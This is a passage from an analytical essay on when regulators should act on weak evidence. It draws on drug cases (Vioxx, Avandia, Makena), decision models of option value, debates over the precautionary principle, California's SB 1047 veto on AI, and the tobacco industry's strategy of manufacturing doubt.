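The FDA relied on heart monitoring in trials that Merck was running to find new uses for Vioxx, rather than on a trial designed to measure heart risk. One of these, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,587 people who had had bowel growths removed. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, a review, reports 1.5 clotting events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a ratio of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), the company made the decision independently of the agency.

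Kweder told the Senate that the discovery resulted from the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials to address its concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, since APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, a month before the VIGOR results were available. The agency can take some credit for insisting on careful heart monitoring. Unlike the officials who deferred the question of leaded gasoline, it made sure someone collected the missing evidence, but it let doctors prescribe the drug widely in the meantime.

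### When the danger became detectable

Two months after the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) published a cumulative meta-analysis of 18 trials, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. Before VIGOR, the pooled trials included about 5,200 patients and only 16 heart attacks, and showed no clear difference. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks and brought the P value down to 0.07. Adding the other trials reported by the end of 2000 gave a risk ratio for heart attack of 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33, P = 0.01). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

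They also tested the naproxen explanation. In 11 observational studies, people on naproxen had a risk of heart attack 14 per cent lower than usual, a reduction much too small to explain the VIGOR results. The true reduction may have been even smaller, because the studies that Merck had funded found larger benefits. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, a 2006 report on another trial of naproxen, noted that several more recent observational studies had found a moderately higher risk in people who took it.

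Merck called Jüni and colleagues' analysis "not comprehensive or new" and complained that it left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. The analysis included only patients with long-term joint, muscle or back complaints, which excluded the Alzheimer's trials. Konstam and colleagues, a group of Merck and outside researchers, had pooled data from the company's wider trial programme in *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001) and found no excess risk compared with placebo.

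In 2009, consultants to lawyers who were suing Merck pooled all 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials and found a higher risk. The analyses used different trials and counted different harms.

| Analysis | Vioxx compared with | Harm counted | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstam and colleagues, 2001 | Placebo | Heart attacks, strokes and some deaths | 0.84 (0.51–1.38) |
| Jüni and colleagues, data to the end of 2000 | Placebo or another painkiller | Heart attacks | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
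| Jüni and colleagues, all data | Placebo only | Heart attacks | 1.04 (0.34–3.12) |
| Lawyers' consultants, data to June 2001 | Placebo | Clotting events and all deaths | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| Lawyers' consultants, data to April 2002 | Placebo | Clotting events and all deaths | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |

The third row shows a weakness in the case for early withdrawal. Most of the evidence in the 2004 analysis came from comparisons with naproxen, and the comparisons with placebo alone were inconclusive. Jüni and colleagues answered that the ratio did not differ significantly between the comparison groups (P = 0.41). But that test was based on only 64 heart attacks, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Their case therefore depends more on the separate evidence that naproxen offers little protection.

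The consultants' analysis avoids the naproxen problem, but Merck objected to it as well. In *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, a letter to the Irish Times, Merck spokesman Rogers pointed out that plaintiffs' lawyers had paid the consultants. He added that the consultants had ignored an expert panel's rulings on which events involved clots, and had counted electrocutions, infections and events long after patients had stopped taking the drug. The payment is a reason to check the work carefully. The inclusion of events unrelated to the drug is a weaker objection, because they should occur about equally often in both groups and make a real difference look smaller, though they could still have exaggerated the risk by chance.

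The evidence in early 2001 was therefore unfavorable to Vioxx but did not prove that the drug was more dangerous than a placebo. It was strong enough to justify a prompt warning and a trial designed to settle the question. Whether it also justified withdrawing the drug depended on how well patients could manage on the several other painkillers available.

The trials also understated how many people Vioxx might harm, because few participants had a history of heart disease. Tennessee's Medicaid programme insures people on low incomes, and its middle-aged and elderly Vioxx users had heart attacks at eight times the rate of the trials' comparison groups. If Vioxx multiplied the risk by 2.24 in both populations, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 users like the trial participants, but one for every 70 users like the Tennessee patients.

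Patient records might have given an earlier warning. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British doctors' records and found 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004. They compared these patients with similar users who had not fallen ill, and also compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with the same person's use in earlier periods. The first comparison would have produced a significant result within three years of the drug's launch in Britain, and the second within two.

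Moslemzadeh and colleagues conclude that monitoring of this kind could have revealed the danger within two years, which may be optimistic. At that point, the second method gave a risk ratio of 3.94, but the first gave 1.48, with an interval that included 1. Use of a new drug normally rises after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one even if it is harmless, and this may have inflated the early result. The researchers also knew which drug to examine, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to screen many drugs and deal with the false alarms.

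### Avandia and the problem of acting on a weak signal

Avandia, a brand of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, is the usual example of a warning that prompted action but that later evidence did not support. The FDA approved it in 1999. In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials, which found that Avandia raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds ratio for death from heart disease and related causes was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.74).

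The analysis relied on only 158 heart attacks, 86 among patients taking Avandia and 72 in the comparison groups. Because more people took Avandia, adding up the trials gives heart attack rates of about 0.55 per cent with the drug and 0.59 per cent without it. The increase appears only when the patients taking Avandia in each trial are compared with that trial's own comparison group. This is the right method because the trials differed in length, in the patients they enrolled and in how they divided them between groups, but it means the result depended heavily on the analysis. The review *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports criticism that Nissen and Wolski left out trials with no events, four from the heart attack analysis and 19 from the analysis of deaths. Another review, *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, notes that the increase in heart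 attacks was not statistically significant under some other, arguably better, methods, although the estimates in all the meta-analyses were in the direction of harm.

*Thiazolidinediones*, a history of this class of drugs, reports that the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that Avandia increased heart risk. They also voted 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. The FDA added a prominent warning that year. In 2010 it severely restricted Avandia, and European regulators suspended sales.

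RECORD, a trial designed to settle the question, was already under way. European regulators had requested it in 2000. It followed 4,447 people for an average of five and a half years and compared Avandia plus one standard diabetes drug with a combination of two standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the main result, published in 2009, as a ratio of 0.99 for hospital admission or death from heart and circulatory disease, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.16. For heart attacks alone, however, the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63.

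Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking Avandia, which could have influenced which events they reported. The FDA therefore asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the data. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke's experts confirmed RECORD's original findings. On 25 November 2013, the FDA announced it was lifting most of the restrictions. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain*, a paper on possible new uses for such drugs, attributes the reversal to RECORD's failure to uphold the 2007 findings.

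But RECORD did not refute the increase in heart attacks that Nissen and Wolski had reported. Its interval includes both no effect and their estimate of a 43 per cent increase. Pooling the two results by the method described above gives a ratio of 1.29, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.64. This calculation is rough and is subject to the same disputes as the 2007 analysis, but it shows that someone who accepted that analysis had reason to lower the estimate after RECORD, not to abandon it. Duke's experts could correct misclassified events, but they could not enlarge the trial or recover unrecorded events.

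It is therefore uncertain whether the 2010 restrictions were a mistake. RECORD gave good evidence against a large overall increase in serious heart and circulatory disease, but it did not rule out a moderate increase in heart attacks. It also confirmed that Avandia makes heart failure more likely, which doctors already knew. Patients who lost access could take other diabetes drugs, so the restrictions probably did limited harm even if the fear of heart attacks was unfounded.

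The dispute led to better evidence about later drugs. *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure* describes how the FDA began to require trials of heart risk for diabetes drugs. From 2008, makers of new diabetes drugs had to rule out an 80 per cent increase in risk before approval and a 30 per cent increase afterwards. These were non-inferiority tests, so an imprecise trial could no longer count as reassurance.

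### Accelerated approval and Makena

The FDA knowingly approves some drugs before confirming that they benefit patients. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* credits the programme with bringing in important treatments, including pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma. Requiring final proof first would have delayed these treatments too.

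Many companies have been slow to produce that proof. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 lacked completed confirmatory trials. Some of these approvals were recent, so not all the missing trials were late. But, as with chemicals, a company that can already sell its product has little reason to hurry.

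Makena, a hormone injection, received accelerated approval in 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the original trial of 463 women, 36 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on placebo. The approval relied on fewer early births as a surrogate for babies' health, and the confirmatory trial was supposed to show that the babies were healthier.

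The confirmatory trial included about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common with Makena (11.0 per cent) and with the placebo (11.5 per cent), giving a risk ratio of 0.95 with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.26. Serious complications or death affected 5.6 per cent of babies in the Makena group and 5.0 per cent in the placebo group. The trial could not exclude a small benefit, but it gave strong evidence against one as large as the original trial had suggested.

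The drug's makers argued that the women in the second trial, most of whom lived outside the United States, had a lower risk of early birth than the American women in the first. This was a reasonable hypothesis to investigate, but it was not evidence that the drug worked in higher-risk women. In 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal. Covis, the drug's maker by then, asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The outside experts voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*.

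Covis repeatedly tried to keep Makena on the market while it ran more studies, Fortune (2023) reported. In March 2023, the company offered to withdraw the drug but wanted several months to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval that April. The FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) also covered eight applications for generic versions. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the hearing and appeal process took nearly three years. The FDA already viewed the drug unfavorably by 2020, so most of the delay after that came from procedure.

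The confirmatory result would have kept Makena off the market if it had come before approval, but because it came afterwards, sales continued during the dispute that followed. Officials and doctors were more reluctant to give up the drug because patients had no other approved drug for this purpose, although the lack of an alternative is a good reason to keep a drug only if it works.

In December 2022, Congress passed a law intended to shorten such disputes, but it came too late to affect the Makena hearing. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on progress every six months. The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure and made it an offence to neglect a required trial.

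Evidence on their effect is still limited because the law passed only four years ago and many confirmatory trials take longer than that. The best recent evidence concerns earlier approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and had full approval by August 2024. Drugs with a large benefit in the confirmatory trial gained full approval sooner, while low benefit or safety concerns at the time of first approval were associated with delay. The study concludes that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a warning.

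To see how much a late trial might matter, suppose 60 per cent of useful drugs have a confirmatory result within three years, but only 30 per cent of useless ones do. A drug that began with an even chance of being useful would then have a 36 per cent chance if it had no result after three years. The real figures are unknown, and the study included only drugs that eventually succeeded. Large benefits are also easier to demonstrate quickly, so a late trial may mean that a drug has a modest benefit rather than none.

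## When waiting for better evidence is justified

Officials who want to protect the public can have good reasons to wait for better evidence, though some people call for more evidence only to delay action. Regulators who act on weak evidence may later find they had less reason to act than they thought, as the FDA did with Avandia.

Waiting can be justified because evidence often improves. The reviewers of the EPA's 2010 draft on formaldehyde found faults in it, and any rule that relied on the draft would have shared them. Rules are also expensive and hard to undo. A company that buys equipment to comply with a rule cannot get its money back if the danger turns out not to exist, and repeal can take years. A premature rule can even delay protection, as happened after a court overturned the EPA's first asbestos ban, which the agency had not analysed sufficiently.

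### Option value

An authority that waits can still act later, but it may be unable to undo an action once taken. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, who published separately that year, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason for caution about irreversible steps.

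Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 10. The valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability, and researchers will find out which within a year. Someone who must decide today should build, because 10 is more than the valley's average value of 8. Waiting a year would reduce the dam's benefits to 9, but the decision-maker could then build if the valley proves worthless, gaining 9, or preserve it if it proves valuable, gaining 16. The average gain is 12.5, so waiting is worth 2.5 more than building now. If engineers could restore a flooded valley at no cost, there would be no reason to wait.

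Regulating and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours restricting a pollutant now if it would stay in the soil for centuries, but it favours waiting if a rule would make factories buy equipment with no other use. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects can be irreversible. Pommeret and Prieur point out in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that these two effects work in opposite directions.

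Whether sunk costs or irreversible environmental damage matters more depends on the case. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs, together with political inflexibility, often matter more, which would favour later or milder rules. Sims re-examines this result for environmental damage that becomes irreversible past a tipping point. The irreversible harm was plainly greater for leaded gasoline, because children could not regain the cognitive ability they had lost, while a refinery that had stopped adding lead could have started again.

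### A worked decision

Suppose a product has a 10 per cent probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the authority does not restrict it, it will cause 100 units of harm, 20 of them within the next year. A rule restricting the product would cost 5 units, on a scale that covers both money and harm, and would prevent any harm that had not yet happened. A free study will report in a year, and it will not mistake a safe product for a dangerous one.

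- Acting now costs 5, whether or not the danger is real.
- Never acting costs 10 per cent of 100, which is 10.
- Waiting for a study that always gives the right answer costs 2.5. Harm during the year accounts for 2 (10 per cent of 20). The rule accounts for the other 0.5 (10 per cent of 5), because the authority adopts it only if the danger is real.

Waiting costs least because there is a 90 per cent chance that the authority will never need the rule. This advantage disappears if the harm comes quickly. If 60 of the 100 in harm occurs during the study, the expected cost of waiting is 6.5, made up of 6 for the harm and 0.5 for the rule.

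A poor study has a similar effect. Suppose that only 20 of the harm occurs during the year, but the study detects a real danger only half the time. There is then a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, the study misses it and the remaining 80 follows. This adds an expected loss of 4 to the 2 for harm during the year. Including 0.25 for the rule, the expected loss from waiting is 6.25.

Waiting is therefore justified only if the study is informative and quick relative to the harm. On these figures, a perfect study is worth waiting for if less than 45 of the harm occurs during the wait. If 20 occurs, the study must detect at least two-thirds of real dangers. Active Site's biology trial had about a 29 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success, so it would fall well short of that threshold.

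Repeated delays to the study can make waiting cost more than acting at the outset, even if each deferral seems sensible at the time. Suppose 20 of the harm occurs each year, and a perfect study is always due in a year but keeps running late. At the start of the second year, the past harm can't be undone, and waiting one more year again seems to cost 2.5, compared with 5 for acting. The same is true a year later. If the study reports after three years, the total cost is 6.5. To avoid this, officials need to lower their estimate of the study's chance of finishing each time it misses a deadline.

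An authority can also take a cheap interim measure. If 60 units of the harm would occur during the study, a temporary restriction that costs 2 units and prevents three-quarters of that harm brings the total to 4, less than the total for either acting fully or simply waiting.

| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 5 |
| Never act | 10 |
| Wait a year for a perfect study, 20 of the harm falls meanwhile | 2.5 |
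| Wait a year for a perfect study, 60 falls meanwhile | 6.5 |
| The same, with an interim measure | 4 |
| Wait a year for a study that misses half of real dangers, 20 falls meanwhile | 6.25 |
| Wait three years for a perfect study, 20 falls each year | 6.5 |

All these figures assume that the authority cannot recover the cost of the rule. If it could recover 4 of the 5 by repealing the rule after a reassuring study, acting now would cost 1.4 on average, less than waiting. A rule that is easy to repeal therefore needs less evidence, provided researchers can still study the danger while the rule is in force.

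### The precautionary principle

The calculation needs a probability, and for a new hazard nobody may have a reliable one. Many governments and treaties then rely on the precautionary principle, which also influenced REACH. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, is stronger. It calls for precautions against a potentially harmful activity even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out.

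Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that regulators should not need certainty of harm. But he believes the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk, and the principle would therefore forbid them all. For example, strict drug approval can keep good medicines from patients, and the substitutes for asbestos may be dangerous too.

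Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to regard nature as harmless, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They may also overlook how unlikely a disaster is, or a rule's other effects.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* presents the criticism of the principle as a dilemma. The weak version of the principle seems trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version contradicts itself. Steel answers that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat. This means that the reasoning that supports a precaution must not also count against it, and that the authority should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test.

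Steel illustrates this with climate change. Suppose a rule requires precautions against any activity that science suggests could be catastrophic. Greenhouse gas emissions meet this condition because they could cause severe suffering for many millions of people. Steel sees little basis for thinking that a carbon tax would also be catastrophic, given estimates that it would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. The rule therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

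This answers Sunstein's objection when the danger is much worse than the remedy. It is less helpful when both are serious, because the result then depends heavily on what "catastrophic" means. Manson, in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, complains that Steel never defines the term clearly enough to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Manson also thinks Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because scientists would use cautious standards of evidence, governments would tell regulators to be cautious, and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' findings.

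Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, limits the principle to a narrower set of cases. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel reports, Gardiner would apply this rule only if four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
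4. Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle avoids contradiction, but Steel considers it close to trivial because almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap and certain way to avoid disaster. The asbestos and benzene disputes were hard because the precautions were expensive and their benefits uncertain. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single formula can describe what careful people do, and offers navigators' varied safety practices as a better model.

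Regulators can often decide with only a rough estimate of how likely the danger is. In the worked example, waiting for the perfect one-year study has a lower expected loss than acting now whenever the probability of danger is below 20 per cent, so an official who can say only that it is between 1 and 15 per cent should still wait. If the estimate is between 10 and 40 per cent, the calculation gives no clear answer, and the case for precaution depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a needless rule.

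### How often alarms prove false

If most warnings proved false, precaution would waste a great deal of money. The review of 88 alleged false alarms by Hansen and colleagues is the main attempt to count them. Two of its researchers describe the work more fully in a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. For Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a case was a genuine false alarm only if regulators had taken a binding measure and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They sorted the cases as follows:

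| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing one risk meant increasing another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 was the most harmful of the four false alarms. A new strain infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one, and it resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials thought distributing it then would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the massive outbreaks began.

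The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the pandemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. The campaign cost more than $120 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. If the government had waited for better evidence, the vaccine might have come too late to be useful.

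The other false alarms did less damage. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in people. The FDA was slow to allow irradiation of food to kill germs, though here the mistake was withholding permission. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for a crop disease that turned out much milder than expected.

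Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their method cannot fully support this. They looked for rules that other writers had called needless, and a handful of works supplied most of the 88 cases, so the cases are not a representative sample of precautionary measures. The sample could overstate or understate how common false alarms are. Critics of regulation presumably chose their best examples, which makes it surprising that only four were false alarms. But they also chose famous scares, and few people would write about a needless limit on an obscure solvent, so the sample may miss false alarms of that kind.

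The definition also excludes excessive rules that address a real danger. The EPA's very expensive plan to ban asbestos pipe could not count as a false alarm, because asbestos causes cancer. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. If regulators had acted in all of them and every hazard had proved harmless, false alarms would rise from four to 36, nearly half of the 77 cases in which Hansen and Tickner did not rule out regulation.

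Even a high rate of false alarms would not prove that regulators act too soon. In the worked example, acting now has the lowest expected loss when the danger is 30 per cent likely, so a regulator that always acted at that probability would be following the best policy even though seven in ten of its rules would be needless. If needless rules are as rare as Hansen and Tickner believe, regulators may be demanding too much evidence.

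### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of research, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early edition's description of an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

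*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on an OECD website, cites Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the point that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. The post suggests that better tests would let governments decide faster and with more confidence. In the worked example, better tests would raise the share of real dangers that a study detects and shorten the wait.

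The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, which would leave time to learn from early problems. Meanwhile, they want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Stronger computer security, for example, is useful whether or not a particular model turns out to be dangerous.

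Resilience reduces the harm done while regulators wait for better evidence. In the example where 60 units of harm occur during the study, halving all the harm would reduce the loss from waiting from 6.5 to 3.5, plus the cost of the resilience measures. The argument is most convincing for harms that build up gradually and that people can repair, such as fraud. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where a single release could do most of the damage. Slow adoption by businesses also offers little protection against a few criminals who adopt AI quickly.

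### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

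In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for rejecting the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to those large models even when they performed basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. But he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

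The veto rejected this bill on its merits and deferred the wider question. Only the last reason concerns missing evidence, since the others are arguments for a different bill. The veto message cites no evaluation of an AI model, so the veto is weak evidence that unclear test results lead to inaction. Technology companies had opposed the bill, but the message doesn't show how much their opposition mattered.

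Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that Newsom had accused it of going both too far and not far enough. A law can do both if it is too strict with some models and ignores others. Wiener also rejected the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis. His stronger point was that the veto left developers with only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce. Those commitments could also create the false sense of security that worried Newsom.

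Newsom asked three academics to lead the analysis he wanted, which Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. It partly confirmed his doubts about regulating models by the cost of building them, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the same performance with less computing power. California enacted a law on frontier AI later that year.

The deferral therefore lasted about a year, and nobody has linked it to a catastrophe of the kind the bill was meant to prevent. This is weak evidence that the delay was wise, because a year without one was likely anyway if the yearly risk was small.

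### When models change faster than studies finish

The evidence changed during the wait. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI models improved rapidly in the nine months after the veto, and that evidence of their possible use in weapons grew even in the three months between the draft and final versions of their report. In February 2025, Anthropic thought its next model would quite likely need stronger safeguards. By May it had added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

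A long study of one model can be out of date when it appears. By the time Active Site published its results, developers had released newer models than those in the trial. Suppose a study finds every danger in an old model, but only half of the dangers in its successor were present in the old one. For a regulator concerned with the successor, this is equivalent to a study that misses half of real dangers, the case in which waiting leads to a loss of 6.25 and acting now to a loss of 5. Research on the old model is still useful for measuring a trend, but it cannot show that the new one is safe.

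Waiting can also remove options. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as an example of how hard it can be to correct a design later. Researchers had long known about the internet's security weaknesses. In 1988, a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it spread out of control, compromising 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the network grew into a commercial system.

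Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on the most serious AI risks inconclusive, and recommended rules that would produce more of it. These rules would require developers to publish information about their models, protect employees who report dangers, give outside evaluators access, and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. Such rules cost less than restrictions on the models and are easier to repeal. In the worked example, if they raised the share of real dangers that a one-year study detects from half to four-fifths, the cost of waiting would fall from 6.25 to 4. Waiting would then cost less than acting now, as long as the rules themselves cost less than 1.

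## Calls for more research as a way to delay

Rules that produce evidence are useful only if someone intends to act on that evidence. Officials may ask for another study because the result could change their decision, because they want to avoid blame for deciding, or because they oppose a rule and want to postpone it. They can word the request the same way in all three cases.

### When a study can change the decision

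Suppose a rule costs 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if a danger is real. The rule is then worth adopting whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent. The existing evidence puts it at 60 per cent, and someone proposes a study that detects half of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. If the study detected no danger, the probability would fall only to 43 per cent, so the rule would be worth adopting whatever the study found. The probability would fall below 5 per cent only if five independent studies of this kind all detected no danger.

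Officials may still prefer to order a study if they expect less blame for harm that occurs while it is under way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that harm will occur without a rule, and officials expect 10 units of blame for adopting a needless rule, 10 for harm after refusing to act, and 3 for harm during a study. Their expected blame is 4 if they adopt the rule, 6 if they refuse, and 1.8 if they order the study. This calculation does not depend on the study's quality, so they have the same expected blame whether the study is useful or not.

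A company that sells a product gains from any study that delays a ban by a year and costs less than a year's profit. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, Thomas Midgley of General Motors estimated in 1923 that leaded gasoline could earn about $36 million a year.

### Blame and ritual

The political scientist Christopher Hood explains in *The Blame Game* (2011) that officials care so much about blame because people feel losses more keenly than gains, so a visible mistake often hurts an official more than a success helps. Hood describes three defences: managing how events look, handing responsibility to someone else, and following procedures that are hard to fault. Referring a hazard to an expert committee combines the second and third.

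Blame avoidance is difficult to prove in any single case because a conscientious official might also call for more research. When the Surgeon General appointed a committee on leaded gasoline in 1925, he may have been glad to share the responsibility. But he had no power to ban the fuel, and appointing a committee was one of the few things he could do.

Checking can also continue out of habit, without anyone wanting to avoid a decision. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power studied the rapid growth of auditing in Britain. Auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they check whether it has a system for checking itself. The organisation learns to produce the records they want. Outsiders feel reassured although they have learned little, and when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is more auditing. The repeated examinations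 of Bernard Madoff's firm partly fit this description, although the examiners' inexperience and poor planning also explain much of their failure to detect his fraud.

### Doubt as a strategy

The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson described a more deliberate method in 2008, which they called "scientific certainty argumentation". It works as follows:

1. Scientists can rarely be certain about a hazard, especially one that is slow or rare.
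2. Defenders of a product persuade the authority that it should not act until scientists are certain.
3. They then need to show only that some doubt remains. They do not have to show that the product is safe.
4. The product stays on sale, because that is the default.

Calling for more research works as a way to delay regulation only when the product can be sold in the meantime. A drug company, for example, gains nothing by stressing how uncertain the evidence is for a medicine it cannot yet sell.

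In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the American workplace safety agency OSHA, describes consultants who help companies delay regulation. One method is to obtain the raw data from a study that found harm and reanalyse them under different assumptions until the result is no longer statistically significant. This can be easy when the original result was only just significant. But reanalysis also exposes real mistakes, so regulators have to judge the new assumptions on their merits.

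In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that some of the same few scientists disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They attribute this mainly to the scientists' hostility to regulation. Without that motive, it is hard to explain why the same people reached the same conclusion on such different subjects, several of them outside their expertise.

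### The tobacco companies

Two important studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. That year, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the committee hired its associate scientific director from a similar body that the sugar industry had created in 1943.

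Between 1953 and 1964, a scientist could honestly have asked for more research on the harms of smoking. Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the evidence against smoking grew in that period but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. She faulted the companies for publicly denying a link that they recognised in internal documents. In July 1963, for example, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote a memo assessing how much the Surgeon General's coming report could damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that senior executives already knew of the dangers.

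The Surgeon General's report established the consensus on the harms of smoking in 1964. The first federal measure, a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking might be hazardous, followed in 1966. Bommasani and colleagues write that tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. A temporary ban on requiring the warning in advertisements was due to end in 1969, which worried manufacturers, according to *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought*, an industry paper from the period.

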